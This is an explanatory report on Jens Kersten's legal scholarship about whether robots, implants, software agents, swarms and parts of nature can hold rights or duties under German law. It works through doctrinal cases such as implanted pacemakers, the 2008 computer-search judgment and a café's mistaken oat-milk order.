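# Jens Kersten on the legal status of robots and intelligent machines

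## Jens Kersten's work and the German law it starts from

Jens Kersten is a German constitutional lawyer and professor of public law at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich. Since at least 2015 he has written about how the law should treat machines that people use as tools, machines that join a human body, and machines that act on their own. The underlying question is who or what can be a legal subject, meaning a holder of rights or duties. German law has settled this for people and companies, but it treats robots only by default, as things that somebody owns. Kersten's alternative is relative legal subjectivity, a legal status that is not all-or-nothing.

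### Career

Kersten studied law in Heidelberg, Leeds and Bonn from 1990 to 1994 and took a doctorate at Humboldt University Berlin in 1999, with a thesis on the legal theorist Georg Jellinek (1851–1911). Kersten completed the habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor, there in 2004. In it, Kersten criticised human cloning under constitutional, European and international law. Convoco's profile, *Prof. Dr Jens Kersten*, also lists membership of the ethics commission of the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, in 2005–06. Kersten then held professorships in planning and environmental law at Dortmund (2006–07) and in public and commercial law at Bayreuth (2007–08), before taking the Munich chair in 2008. LMU Munich's law faculty page, *Prof. Dr. jur. Jens Kersten*, still listed Kersten in that chair in the winter term of 2023/24, and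 an undated author page at the university's Center for Advanced Studies, *Prof. Dr. Jens Kersten*, gives the same post.

Machines are a sideline in Kersten's work. The faculty page lists five research fields, including biomedicine and law, nature and society in the Anthropocene, and the dangers facing democracy, but it doesn't list machines or AI. Rachel Carson Center's *Jens Kersten* (2012), written when Kersten was a visiting professor at that environmental research centre, lists planning law, bioethics and demographic change. Only the publisher's biography, Duncker & Humblot's *Jens Kersten*, lists a topic close to machines or AI, "digital governance and democracy".

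Kersten's early work on Jellinek is about what a legal status consists of. In 2011 Kersten brought out a new edition of Jellinek's *System der subjektiven öffentlichen Rechte* ("System of subjective public rights", 1892, second edition 1905). Jellinek split a citizen's standing towards the state into four relations: a passive status (duties), a negative one (freedom), a positive one (claims to services) and an active one (participation). A person can have some of these without the others. A Canadian living in Munich, for example, pays German taxes, enjoys freedom of opinion and can claim some public benefits, but cannot vote in a federal election. Jellinek was writing about people, but anyone who has worked with this scheme for years will naturally ask which rights and duties somebody has, rather than only whether that somebody is a person.

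### The writings on machines

Computers first appear in Kersten's list of works as office equipment, in a 2001 article on data processing by staff councils. Kersten's more interesting route to robots was through other unusual candidates for legal attention. Kersten (2012), in *Leviathan und Hive*, examined swarm intelligence and the state's legal order, including human swarms such as Critical Mass, mass bicycle rides with no official organiser, and Carrotmob, where shoppers descend on a business together to reward it. A 2014 book on the Anthropocene considers animals, plants and landscapes as new actors in the legal system. A chapter from the same year discusses the legal status of "totipotent human artefacts", artificially made human cells that could each develop into a whole organism. By the time of the first major article on machines, Kersten had spent a decade on things that people make,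 or that form by themselves, and that fit badly into existing legal categories.

The writings that bear on machines are these:

- *Menschen und Maschinen* ("People and machines", 2015), in the law journal JuristenZeitung: the legal outlines of instrumental, symbiotic and autonomous constellations between the two.
- *Die maschinelle Person* ("The machine person", 2016), in a collection on robots, computers and hybrids: whether our stock of machines needs new rules.
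- *Relative Rechtssubjektivität* ("Relative legal subjectivity", 2017): autonomous automata and emergent swarms as legal subjects. It appeared in a theme issue of a journal for the sociology of law, ZfRS's *Neue Theorien des Rechtssubjekts* (2017).
- *Die Konsistenz des Menschlichen* ("The consistency of the human", 2017): posthuman and transhuman sides of the legal idea of autonomy.
- *Arbeit 4.0* ("Work 4.0", 2017), a book with the labour lawyer Richard Giesen: employment law for digital workplaces, including whether machines that work in symbiosis with people end up using those people as instruments.
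- *Unterwachen und Schlafen* (2018), a review essay in the journal Rechtswissenschaft: what becomes of freedom and responsibility when machines no longer have visible controls. The title, roughly "under-watching and sleeping", plays on the German title of Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*.
- *KI-Kunst* ("AI art", 2019) and the blog post *KI als Künstlerin* ("AI as artist", November 2020): artificial intelligence and art, in the first case with an eye to artistic freedom.
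- *Realitätsverschiebungen* ("Shifts of reality", 2021): augmented and virtual reality in politics and constitutional law.

The faculty's list of his publications runs to 2023, and no work from its last two years has machines or AI in its title. Kersten had by then turned mainly to ecology, most notably in *Das ökologische Grundgesetz* ("The ecological constitution", 2022), which calls for recognising rights of nature. His work on machines thus falls mostly between 2015 and 2021, before ChatGPT and its successors brought conversational AI into general use. Of the main texts, *Leviathan und Hive* and the 2018 essay are free to read online. The 2015 and 2017 articles are behind paywalls, so this report relies on accounts of their arguments in works that cite them.

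### Subjects, objects and legal capacity

The German Civil Code, in force since 1900, deals first with persons and then with things. Persons are the subjects of the law, who can own, owe, sue and inherit. Things are its objects, and section 90 defines them as corporeal objects. A robot vacuum cleaner is a thing, so its owner may sell it or scrap it. If it knocks over a neighbour's vase, the machine itself cannot owe damages, and the neighbour has to look for a person to hold liable, such as the owner, the manufacturer or whoever set it going. Animals have fallen awkwardly between persons and things since 1990, when the legislature added section 90a. It states that animals are not things but applies the rules for things to them, with adjustments, unless a special rule exists.

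Legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and duties, makes someone a subject. Section 1 of the Code gives it to every human being on completion of birth, with no further condition, and an adult who falls into a coma keeps it in full. A one-day-old baby can own a block of flats and owe the property tax on it. But the baby cannot let one of the flats, because making contracts requires a separate ability, which the Code denies to children under seven and restricts until eighteen. Children under seven also do not owe damages for harm they cause.

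Section 1 has no intelligence test, which matters because debates about robots easily turn into debates about how intelligent they are. It covers a human being with no mental abilities but not a brilliant machine, because the machine was not born to human parents. Someone who wants rights or duties for machines therefore needs an argument other than intelligence.

Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, begin from autonomous machines. These machines learn, can change their own rules of behaviour as a result, and are meant to become able to make decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control. By default, the law treats a robot as a thing that belongs to someone, which works best when a human decision is behind whatever the robot does. The more a machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned after leaving the factory, the harder it is to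 find that decision.

### Juristic persons and Article 19(3)

German law has long recognised non-humans as legal subjects. A juristic person is an organisation that the law treats as holding rights and duties in its own name. The most common business example is the GmbH, the limited liability company, which comes into existence when it is entered in the commercial register. It can then own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its creditors can normally reach only the company's assets, not those of its shareholders. A juristic person doesn't even need members or shareholders. A foundation has neither and consists of a fund of assets devoted to a purpose.

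Companies are the obvious precedent for an "electronic person", a proposed status under which an autonomous machine could itself hold rights or duties, above all liability. They show that a legal subject needs neither a body nor a mind, and that the legislature can create new kinds of legal subject when it finds them useful. But the precedent is weak in one respect, because a company acts only through people. A GmbH must have a human managing director, whereas a self-directing machine can make decisions without such a person.

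Legal capacity under the Civil Code does not determine whether an organisation can invoke basic rights, which are rights against the state. Article 19(3) of the constitution extends these rights to domestic juristic persons insofar as the nature of each right permits. A company can therefore rely on the protection of property and the freedom to pursue an occupation, but not on the right to life or bodily integrity, because it has neither a life nor a body. In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the provision to juristic persons from other EU member states as well.

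German constitutional law already allows an entity to hold one basic right but not another. State bodies generally hold no basic rights, because their job is to respect them. Yet the Court lets a public broadcaster invoke the freedom of broadcasting, though not the right of property.

Under the wording of Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, a machine could gain basic rights only in two steps. A statute would first have to make it a juristic person, and a court would then have to decide, right by right, which basic rights apply to it. The court's answer would depend on why organisations have basic rights at all. In a 1967 decision, the Constitutional Court looked to the people behind the organisation, reasoning that basic rights reach a juristic person when its formation and activity express the free development of human beings. On that reasoning, a robot acting for nobody would have no basic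 rights, while a robot run by an association for its members might have some. Many scholars prefer to ask whether the organisation is exposed to state power as an individual would be, a test that at least allows for a rights-holder with no people behind it.

### The unborn heir

German law has a middle category between the full subject and the mere object, called partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), which is limited to certain rights, duties or purposes. The standard example is a child before birth. Under section 1 the child does not yet have legal capacity, and under section 1923(1) only someone alive at the time of a death can inherit. These two rules alone would disinherit every child whose father dies during the pregnancy, so section 1923(2) treats a child already conceived at the time of the death as born before it.

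Suppose a man dies without a will and leaves €400,000. His wife is five months pregnant, and they have one daughter. Under the default marital property regime, the widow takes half, €200,000, and the children share the rest. The family cannot divide the children's half until the birth, because nobody knows how many children will share it. If the baby is born alive, each child gets €100,000. If it is stillborn, it never inherited anything, and the daughter gets €200,000.

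If the baby lives for only an hour, it inherits €100,000 and then leaves an estate of its own. Half goes to the mother and half to the sister, who takes the dead father's place. The mother ends up with €250,000 and the daughter with €150,000, so the hour of life shifts €50,000 from the daughter to the mother compared with a stillbirth. The legal status that allows this began months before birth and covered very little besides inheritance.

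It also covered other cases. If someone unlawfully kills a person who would have owed the child maintenance, section 844(2) gives the child a claim for the loss, even if it had been conceived but not yet born at the time of the injury. Each such right needs its own legal basis.

How much the example shows is debatable. Under the Code, the unborn child "counts as" born. Some jurists read this as a fiction that works only retroactively, so that a person with full legal capacity comes into being at birth and is then treated as having existed earlier. Others hold that the unborn child is already a legal subject for the purpose of inheriting, on condition of a live birth. The second reading fits better with the idea that legal status can be partial, since on the first the Code contains no partial legal subjects at all. On either reading, the child is on its way to full legal capacity and a robot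 is not, so the example shows at most that the law can limit a status to a particular purpose, and gives no reason to do so for machines.

An example without this drawback comes from business. For most of the twentieth century, the simple civil-law partnership, such as a few building firms that join up for one project, had no legal capacity of its own. In January 2001 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that such a partnership has legal capacity *insofar as* it acquires rights and duties of its own by taking part in legal dealings. The judges based the partnership's legal status on what it was actually doing. The legislature wrote a version of this rule into the Civil Code only with effect from 2024.

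Verfassungsblog's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* makes a similar proposal for software. When software agents decide autonomously, people lose control, and there are gaps in liability that a law built around human actors cannot close. The prevailing view in German private law is that the existing tools are sufficient. The article rejects this view and proposes a legal status for software agents that is limited to their role as digital assistants. They would have partial legal subjectivity, not the full legal capacity of section 1.

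## A searched computer, an implant and an autonomous robot: the three relations in the 2015 article

Kersten's 2015 article *Menschen und Maschinen* calls the relation between person and machine instrumental when the machine is a tool, symbiotic when it joins a human body and autonomous when it acts on its own. In *Deanthropocentric Legal Subjectivity* (2025), Jann Maatz, a doctoral student in law at Giessen, discusses the tool and the implant, citing Kersten for one point about each. Maatz then goes well beyond those points to discuss claims for damages over hacked computers.

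### The searched computer

In December 2006 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia amended the statute on its domestic intelligence service to let the service secretly break into computers, read what was stored on them and monitor their use. The journalist Bettina Winsemann and several lawyers, including the former federal interior minister Gerhart Baum, challenged the law before the Federal Constitutional Court, as Ermert reported for Intellectual Property Watch in March 2008.

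The existing basic rights left a gap. The secrecy of telecommunications protects a message in transit, but not a draft letter on a hard disk. The inviolability of the home doesn't protect a laptop in a café. The right to informational self-determination, which the Court had developed in 1983, lets people decide what happens to their personal data, but it fits best when an authority collects particular pieces of information. Someone who breaks into a whole computer gets access to years of letters, photos and bank statements at once.

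In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008*, the Federal Constitutional Court derived a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems from the general right of personality. An intruder breaches confidentiality by secretly reading a system's contents, and integrity by gaining control of the system, even before copying any files.

Despite this right, the state may covertly infiltrate a computer if there are factual indications of a specific danger to life, limb or liberty, or to public interests on which the existence of the state or of its people depends. In principle a judge must also approve the search. The North Rhine-Westphalian power fell well short of these requirements. The Court declared it void, partly because it was too unclear, according to *Die Online-Durchsuchung und die Angst vor dem Überwachungsstaat*, an essay from the civil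 liberties organisation Humanistische Union. The same law also let the service secretly monitor internet communications. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the judgment, the Court found this disproportionate too, because it allowed large-scale surveillance, even of third parties, before any concrete danger had arisen.

The new right covers systems that can hold enough personal data to give a telling picture of someone's life, such as a PC or a smartphone, but not a heating control without a network connection. It does not depend on ownership, so an employee who uses a company laptop as their own can invoke it.

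Maatz cites Kersten for the point that the judgment brings rights of personality into an instrumental relation between a person and a machine. Maatz also quotes Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, one of the judges in the case, who wrote later in 2008 that the constitution does not protect the system "for its own sake". It protects the system only as far as its confidentiality and integrity matter to somebody's personality. If intelligence officers plant spyware on two identical laptops, one sealed in a shop and the other used daily by a doctor for five years, the shop can complain of interference with its property, but only the doctor can invoke the right from 2008. If the doctor wipes the laptop and sells it, the protection does not pass to the buyer.

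Many scholars criticised the new right. One of them, whom Humanistische Union quotes, called it a devaluation of informational self-determination, which the scholar thought already gave enough protection. If so, we can learn little about machines from the case, because protecting the data would have been enough. The Court's position is more convincing, at least on tampering, because a rule about collecting data poorly describes what an officer has done by gaining the ability to switch on a microphone or plant a file.

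### The pacemaker

Before it is implanted, a pacemaker is a thing under section 90 of the Civil Code. The manufacturer owns it and, when selling it to a hospital, may keep title until the hospital pays. On the prevailing view, the pacemaker stops being a thing once it is implanted, because it becomes part of a living person's body, which is not a thing and which nobody owns, including the patient. The manufacturer then loses title even if the hospital never pays, and has only a claim for the money.

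Maatz cites Kersten for the idea that a thing becomes part of the legal subject when it integrates symbiotically with a body. Maatz calls this an "ascent", which is slightly misleading because the pacemaker gains no legal status of its own. The patient remains the only legal subject after the operation, and the patient's rights now extend to a device that was previously part of someone's stock.

The change matters most when somebody breaks the device. Section 823(1) makes a person liable for culpably injuring another's body or property, but section 253(2) allows money for pain and suffering only for injuries to body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination. Someone who carelessly breaks a boxed pacemaker owes its price, but if the pacemaker is implanted, they also owe compensation for the injury. They may also be prosecuted for negligent bodily harm, whereas careless damage to property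 is not a crime.

A bailiff collecting the patient's debts cannot seize the pacemaker, because once implanted it is not legally a thing. Police who want it as evidence need a power to intrude on the body, which Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure gives them. But only a doctor may carry out the procedure, and only if it poses no risk to the suspect's health, which rules out removing a pacemaker the suspect depends on.

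A newer problem is that companies renting out networked goods sometimes want to switch them off remotely when the customer stops paying. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil cases, struck down a standard-form clause that let a company block rented car batteries in this way. The supplier of an implant would be in a much weaker legal position than the battery company, because it would no longer own the device and switching it off would be an attack on the patient's body.

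When a surgeon replaces a pacemaker because its battery has run down, the old one becomes a thing again. Maatz calls such reversals "descents" and reports that most scholars treat a separated body part as the property of the person it came from. It is less obvious that the same rule should apply to a used implant, since it was originally someone else's product.

The usual test for whether a device belongs to the body is whether it is firmly and permanently connected to it. This test works well for artificial hips and knees. German surgeons implant about 210,000 hips and 175,000 knees a year, according to 2010 figures in Biller-Bomhardt and Ettl (*Prothesen und Human Enhancement*, 2022). The test also works for an artificial leg that the wearer takes off at night, which legally remains a thing.

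Bone-anchored legs are harder to classify. A metal stem grows into the thighbone, a connector passes through the skin, and the outer leg clips on to it. If a car hits the wearer and smashes the whole assembly, the test treats the damage down to the connector as bodily injury and the damage below it as property damage, even though the wearer walks on the outer leg. Biller-Bomhardt and Ettl also mention microchips that people have implanted to open doors or pay in shops. Such a chip sits in the body as firmly as a pacemaker but does nothing for it. If pacemakers belong to the body because of the work they do there, the chip may not.

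Networked devices raise a further difficulty because part of the system may lie outside the patient. Fröhlich (2018), in the magazine Forum Recht, discusses implants that stimulate the brain to suppress the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and interfaces that let severely paralysed people communicate through brain activity alone. Fröhlich asks whether their components are parts of a body or things and, if they are things, who owns them. Fröhlich leaves this open but points out that outside access can infringe both bodily integrity and the right from 2008. Suppose a hacker copies the recordings from a brain implant. This breaches the confidentiality of an information technology system without harming the patient's body. If the hacker then turns the stimulator off, the tremor returns, which is a bodily injury.

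### From frozen sperm to hacked laptops

German judges had extended the legal concept of the body beyond the skin long before this, in a case about frozen sperm. A man facing surgery that would leave him infertile had a clinic freeze some of his sperm. The clinic later destroyed it, although he had asked for it to be kept. The sperm had practically no market value as property, and the law does not compensate distress over lost property. The man could therefore obtain substantial compensation only if destroying the sperm counted as an injury to his body.

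The Federal Court of Justice held in November 1993 that destroying a man's stored sperm had injured his body, and awarded him DM 25,000. The judges started with tissue that a doctor removes in order to put it back, such as skin for a graft. If the patient wants the tissue back to preserve or restore a bodily function, it forms a "functional unit" with the body even while separate from it. The sperm was never going to return to the man's body, but it was meant for reproduction, which is also a bodily function, so the judges applied the same reasoning to it.

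Most scholars reject the ruling, as Maatz acknowledges. Malte Gruber, a legal scholar on whom Maatz relies heavily, accepts a functional idea of the body but objects to letting the body's limits depend on one person's will. Other people must be able to recognise what belongs to a body, if only because they are liable for damaging it.

Maatz's contribution is to combine the ruling with the 2008 judgment. Maatz reasons that if a computer can hold part of someone's personality, the person and the computer also form a functional unit, and the computer is comparable to a body part. The owner of a hacked laptop could then claim money from a private hacker for non-material harm, on top of the cost of repairs, and the owner's heirs could inherit that claim. Gruber had already argued for much of this.

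Maatz then applies the idea to digital twins, simulations of a patient's body that a constant flow of data keeps up to date. Nobody has built one of a whole body, though there are twins of single organs such as the heart and the liver. Someone who falsifies the twin's data could cause a misdiagnosis. Maatz wants the interference itself to trigger liability, even if the patient is not physically harmed. He compares such interference to medical treatment without consent, which violates the patient's rights even when it goes well. The human being remains the holder of the rights, and Maatz expressly does not argue for turning computers into persons.

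The weak step in Maatz's argument is the one from the sperm to the laptop. The judges in 1993 relied on a bodily function, whereas Maatz concedes that the link between a person and a computer is psychological. The 2008 judgment protects the laptop through the general right of personality and does not require it to be part of anyone's body. German courts already award money for serious violations of that right, so victims of hacking have some remedy. Maatz's proposal would make the money easier to get and would let the claim survive the victim, since the courts generally let claims for violations of personality lapse on death.

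### The robot that nobody instructed

A tool or implant always belongs to a person whose rights are at stake, but when a machine acts autonomously, it is difficult to attribute its actions to a person.

The 2018 review essay *Unterwachen und Schlafen* shows most clearly what Kersten means by autonomy, although it appeared three years after the scheme and discusses other people's work. Its examples include self-driving cars, care systems that make decisions affecting a patient's health, and weapons that decide on their own whom to kill. In each case people hand over a decision, often in situations where, as Kersten remarks, they are thoroughly unsure what would be right. Many of these machines also no longer need an active user. A care system, unlike a drill, may act even when its patient has forgotten that it is there.

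The essay does not treat such machines as autonomous in the way that people are. Kersten welcomes a proposal by the philosopher Suzana Alpsancar to combine Bruno Latour's view that things can be actors, which helps to describe what machines do, with a broadly Kantian notion of autonomy as self-government, which guides ethics and law. Under this combined approach, a machine can act and even decide without having the kind of autonomy on which human responsibility rests.

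German private law usually traces an event to a human choice. Forster and Rieder give the example of high-frequency trading, where an algorithm sets the timing, number and volume of orders and determines whether a human should exceptionally take one over. A contract requires declarations of intent, and the Civil Code does not provide for a "machine declaration". Lawyers commonly deal with this by treating the order as the trading firm's own, because the firm switched the system on and meant to be bound by its output. This reasoning is plausible when the program follows the firm's rules, but strained when the program has arrived at a strategy that nobody at the firm would recognise.

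Accidents raise the same difficulty. Suppose a delivery robot learns over several months that cutting through a courtyard saves time, and it knocks over a pedestrian there. Liability under section 823(1) requires intention or negligence. Neither the owner nor the programmers chose the route, though the programmers wrote the procedure by which the robot learned it. The pedestrian would have to show that one of them should have foreseen the danger and prevented it, for example by barring the robot from courtyards.

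However, the law has other ways of dealing with harm that nobody chose. If a pet dog bites a visitor, its keeper is liable even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper of a car is liable for accidents in much the same way, whether a person or a computer is driving. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and take account of what it learns after sale.

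Kersten treats self-driving cars similarly in the 2018 essay, dividing responsibility among developers and manufacturers, owners and users, the legislature and the traffic authorities. The division depends partly on the design of the controls, since it is fairer to blame a user who could have intervened than one who could not. Whether such rules are enough, or whether the robot needs a status of its own, is a separate question.

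### Devices that fit more than one heading

A single device can fall under two constellations, or all three. Biller-Bomhardt and Ettl describe bionic hands that take commands from a smartphone app, read muscle signals through electrodes on the skin, and learn by themselves which signal goes with which movement. Such a hand is a thing while it lies on a bedside table and functions as a body part when worn, although it comes off too easily to pass the test of firm connection. If it has learned a signal wrongly and crushes another passenger's fingers on a train, that passenger faces the same problem as the pedestrian in the courtyard. The answers can also differ, since a court could treat the hand as part of the wearer's body and still decide that the manufacturer must pay for the injury.

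Other writers draw the boundaries between the three relations differently. Kersten discusses the searched computer as an instrument, whereas Maatz starts from the same judgment and concludes that the computer is close to a body part. Kersten's doctoral student Rossipaul (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in Kommunikation und Kunst*, applies the three constellations to art. He uses "symbiotic" for cooperation between an artist and an AI system, as on Taryn Southern's album *I Am AI*, where no machine joins a body. His instrumental examples include AARON, a drawing program written by the painter Harold Cohen, and his autonomous ones include e-David, a painting robot from the University of Konstanz. The technology alone doesn't explain this classification, because AARON could compose a picture without step-by-step instructions and e-David is a robot arm that works to its programmers' design.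 The classification has to rest on a decision about who the artist is, which is what a court would want to know.

Some cases fit none of the three relations well. In a Verfassungsblog article on digital legal subjects, the legal theorist Gunther Teubner distinguishes the risk of computers acting in a network from the risks of autonomous software and of close cooperation between people and software. If hundreds of trading programs react to one another and cause a crash, each may have worked as intended, and no single machine's relation to a person explains the result.

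Classification determines the legal result most directly for implants, because damages for pain and suffering can depend on whether the device counts as part of the body. But a statute may produce the same result however the device is classified. For example, a bailiff cannot seize even a detachable artificial leg, because the Code of Civil Procedure exempts things that debtors need for their health.

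Classifying a machine as a tool determines little about how the law treats it. A hammer and a laptop are both tools, but the Constitutional Court protected the laptop because of how much it can reveal about its user. Calling a machine autonomous also does not determine who pays when it causes harm. Auer (2019) argues more broadly against Teubner in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* that describing software as an actor does not oblige the law to treat it as one.

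## Legal status by degree for robots, swarms, animals and plants

Kersten treats the question of who should be a legal subject as a practical one. In *Who Needs Rights of Nature?*, Kersten (2017) writes that lawyers "travel with very light luggage" when they use the concept of the person. They apply it where it is appropriate, practical or fair in resolving a conflict. A follower of Aristotle or Kant, by contrast, will hesitate to call an animal or a stone a person, and should hesitate just as much over a company.

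### What Kersten concludes about machines

Rossipaul counts the 2015 article among the works that take this functional approach, in which a machine's legal status depends on what the status is for and does not require the machine to have a soul, consciousness or will of its own. Forster and Rieder cite the same article to argue that the constitution centres on human beings but allows exceptions where social, legal or economic reasons call for them, and that recognising robots as legal subjects is therefore not unconstitutional as such. The Constitutional Court has already granted basic rights to foundations, which have no members, and this supports the argument.

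On this account, Kersten's 2015 position permits an electronic person without recommending one. The 2017 essay on nature mentions two fields in which lawyers were already discussing the idea: trade, and "ambient assisted living", which means sensors and devices that help old or ill people to live at home. By 2023 Kersten had gone further. According to LMU's *On the fundamental rights of foxes* (2023), an article about his book *Das ökologische Grundgesetz*, he expects that autonomous forms of AI will make it necessary to recognise new electronic or digital persons. But this is a passing comparison in a discussion of nature, and it leaves open whether such a person should pay damages, make contracts or bring lawsuits.

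Kersten's interest also differs from that of most private lawyers, who mainly want to know who pays for damage. Rossipaul writes that few scholars have examined whether AI could hold basic rights, and names Kersten as the main exception, citing the 2015 article and *Relative Rechtssubjektivität*. Rossipaul's own book proposes partial legal capacity for AI and concludes that a social bot, a program that posts on social media, can itself hold the freedom of opinion.

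### More or fewer rights, and rights towards whom

A graded legal status is easy to confuse with a relative one. A status is graded if one legal subject can have more rights than another, and relative, in the strict sense, if its holder has rights only towards certain parties or for certain purposes.

A care robot that could hold only one right, ownership of an account with €10,000 in it, would have a low legal status, even though everybody would have to respect that right. A second care robot might be able to make any contract and bring any claim, but only in dealings with the health insurer that operates it. It would have many more rights than the first robot, but no legal standing towards the patient's family.

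German law already gives works councils a legal status something like the second robot's. A works council, the elected body that represents a firm's employees, can demand that the employer pay for the expert advice it needs, and can take the employer to court. It cannot inherit a house, because its legal status covers only its job and mostly concerns its relationship with the employer.

Kersten's phrase "relative legal subjectivity" rules out an all-or-nothing status, but it isn't clear from the phrase alone which of these two ideas he means. "Relative" also shouldn't be read as "relational", which would suggest that status grows out of relationships. His proposals for animals and plants are clearly graded, since each kind of holder gets its own selection of basic rights.

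### An order for oat milk

A mistaken purchase by a software agent illustrates the differences. Suppose Anna runs a café and lets an agent handle the purchasing. The agent wrongly predicts a shortage and orders 3,000 litres of oat milk from a wholesaler for €6,000. Anna can use perhaps a tenth of the milk before it goes off.

If the agent is a tool, the order counts as Anna's own and she owes €6,000. German law lets people rescind contracts for certain mistakes, but a wrong forecast is generally not one of them. Anna also lacks the fourteen-day right to withdraw that consumers usually have for online purchases, because she is buying for a business. Her best hope is a claim against the software supplier, if the program was defective. If the agent is so autonomous that a court no longer treats the order as her declaration, there is no contract and the wholesaler keeps the unsold milk.

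Suppose that the agent is a partial legal subject that can only represent its user. It makes its own declaration in Anna's name. If she set no limit on orders, she owes €6,000 as before. If she capped them at €1,000, the contract binds her only if she approves it. If she refuses, the wholesaler would normally claim against the representative, because section 179 of the Civil Code makes someone who acts without authority personally liable. But as Forster and Rieder point out, this representative has no money. Gunther Teubner, who proposes this status, would make users liable for their agents' wrongful decisions. Anna would then probably owe the wholesaler the cost of the wasted delivery, but not the price of the milk.

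An electronic person with its own assets could order in its own name, so it would own the milk and owe the €6,000. If it had €2,000, the wholesaler could collect that and whatever the milk fetched on resale, and Anna would owe nothing. An insurer or a fund might cover the rest, but Forster and Rieder report the objection that a fund doesn't reliably protect victims against insolvency. A cautious wholesaler would ask Anna for a guarantee before dealing with her agent, and if she gave one, she would be liable again.

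The choice of status largely determines who bears the loss. Kersten's practical test is which result is fair, and that may well depend on the parties. A wholesaler, unlike a pedestrian run over by a robot, can check a customer's credit and demand security.

### Swarms

A swarm is harder to fit into these forms. In *Leviathan und Hive*, Kersten used the term for people who act together without central control or hierarchy and achieve more than the sum of their individual contributions. His examples range from beach parties on the island of Sylt with up to 5,000 guests to the 2011 protests in Cairo. He warns against drawing conclusions from ants or fish, because people swarm under different mental and social conditions. The swarm is a useful metaphor because it groups cases that lawyers would otherwise treat separately.

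In a case resembling Anna's, anonymous internet users sometimes persecute a person by ordering hundreds or thousands of goods in that person's name. Kersten calls this one of the milder forms of such attacks, which can go as far as threatening someone's life. The victim doesn't owe anything for the goods because they didn't order them. Each participant, if found, is responsible for their own order, but the harm comes from the number of orders they all placed together.

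The Civil Code has a partial answer in section 830, which makes each person who knowingly commits a wrong together with others liable for the whole damage. This works for a group with a shared plan but is much less helpful if each participant is a program carrying out its own task.

To treat the swarm itself as a legal subject, a court would have to know whom to notify, whose money to seize, and whether today's swarm is still the one that did the damage last week. A company has a register entry, a director and assets for these purposes. In practice, German courts have looked for an organiser behind the swarm. In 2007 the trade union ver.di called a flash mob in a Berlin supermarket during a strike, and about forty people blocked the tills by making small purchases and left full trolleys behind. The Federal Labour Court held in 2009 that unions may in principle use this tactic, but the employer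 must be able to tell that a union is behind it, partly because the union would owe damages for an unlawful action.

Teubner accepts that personification reaches its limit with networks of algorithms, because nobody can identify the actor or trace the causes. On Verfassungsblog he proposes that the law create "risk pools". Everyone whose decisions or programs enter a defined area would have to join its pool and share liability. The pools would compensate victims without anyone having to decide what a swarm is. They would also make careful operators pay for harm caused by careless ones, and a legislature would have to set the limits of each pool with very little information.

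### The river Elbe in five legal forms

Kersten's comparison with nature is easier to follow because the essay *Who Needs Rights of Nature?* sets out five ways the law can deal with nature. Suppose a chemical plant poisons a stretch of the Elbe where nobody fishes.

Traditionally, the law treats nature as a thing and protects it only indirectly, through people's rights. If someone poisons a river, a farmer whose cattle drink from it can sue, but nobody's rights are affected if the poison harms only wild fish.

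International law has a second concept, the common heritage of humanity, but it covers only charismatic parts of nature, such as the Antarctic, and doesn't prevent their exploitation. Kersten considers the "common concern of humanity" in the 1992 biodiversity convention weaker still, because states feared losing control over their natural resources.

Third, a constitution can oblige the state to protect nature. Article 20a of the German constitution has done this for the environment since 1994 and expressly for animals since 2002. But it gives no rights to citizens or to the river, so nobody can sue based on Article 20a alone. Kersten mocks its cautious wording as an *Angstklausel*, a clause written out of fear that protection might go too far.

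The fourth approach is a human right to a favourable environment, as in Russia's 1993 constitution. A resident could then sue over the poison, but the right would still exist for the sake of people.

Finally, the river itself can have rights. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature a right to respect for its existence and life cycles, and anyone may call on the authorities to enforce it. Kersten favours this approach but stresses that nature wouldn't win every case, because courts would still weigh its rights against social and economic interests.

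### What Kersten proposes for foxes and forests

*Das ökologische Grundgesetz* turns this into proposals for changing Germany's Basic Law. According to LMU, Kersten would add ecology to the basic principles in Article 20(1), give the environment minister a right to object to important government decisions, and extend Article 19(3), the rule on basic rights for juristic persons, to "ecological persons". He argues that if companies, which he calls "dead capital", can hold basic rights, living nature has an even stronger claim to them.

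The rights would differ by holder. A fox could have the rights to life, physical integrity and freedom of movement. A forest or a lake could have a right to integrity, or to the inviolability of its "home". Kersten would recognise individual animals, but only emblematic individual plants, such as a giant redwood. Other plants would have protection as part of an ecosystem, so people could still pick daisies but not poison the meadow. A nature park might own itself. Human dignity would still belong only to people.

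The legislature would decide which parts of nature to recognise and who would represent them. An individual advocate might represent a single animal or tree, and an association might represent a more complex system. For a large river such as the Elbe or the Rhine, the legislature could let anyone in the world bring a claim. German conservation groups can already challenge some projects, but Kersten thinks they sue too rarely for the scale of the problem.

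### Which of these reasons apply to machines

The legal status of companies is a good precedent here, and Kersten's view that legal systems are free to choose their concepts also applies. However, that freedom alone doesn't give them a reason to create a new status.

Kersten's argument about access to the courts doesn't carry over to robots. He maintains that, in a liberal society, only those who can sue are heard in politics. The fish in the Elbe suffer damage and have no claimant, so giving the river a right to sue provides one. When a robot injures a pedestrian, there is already a claimant with a lawyer, but there may be no defendant. A legal status designed to provide one would consist mainly of duties and a source of money.

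The argument about power may even count against a legal status for robots. Kersten holds that the real resistance to rights of nature comes from those who want to own, use or pollute it without hindrance. A legal status for rivers would restrict them, whereas one for robots could benefit the companies that build and run the machines, if victims could then claim only against the robot and its limited funds.

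The argument from the legal status of dead capital to that of living nature also does not extend to machines, because it depends on nature being alive. Kersten instead bases his prediction of electronic persons on their autonomy.

Forster and Rieder describe an ancient case of a non-human defendant. Landowners sued a river in Asia Minor after it flooded their land, and the river had to pay a fine. The money came from the fares people paid to cross, so the passengers bore the cost. By contrast, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to protect the rights of the Māori communities who live with it.

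### The dispute over the electronic person

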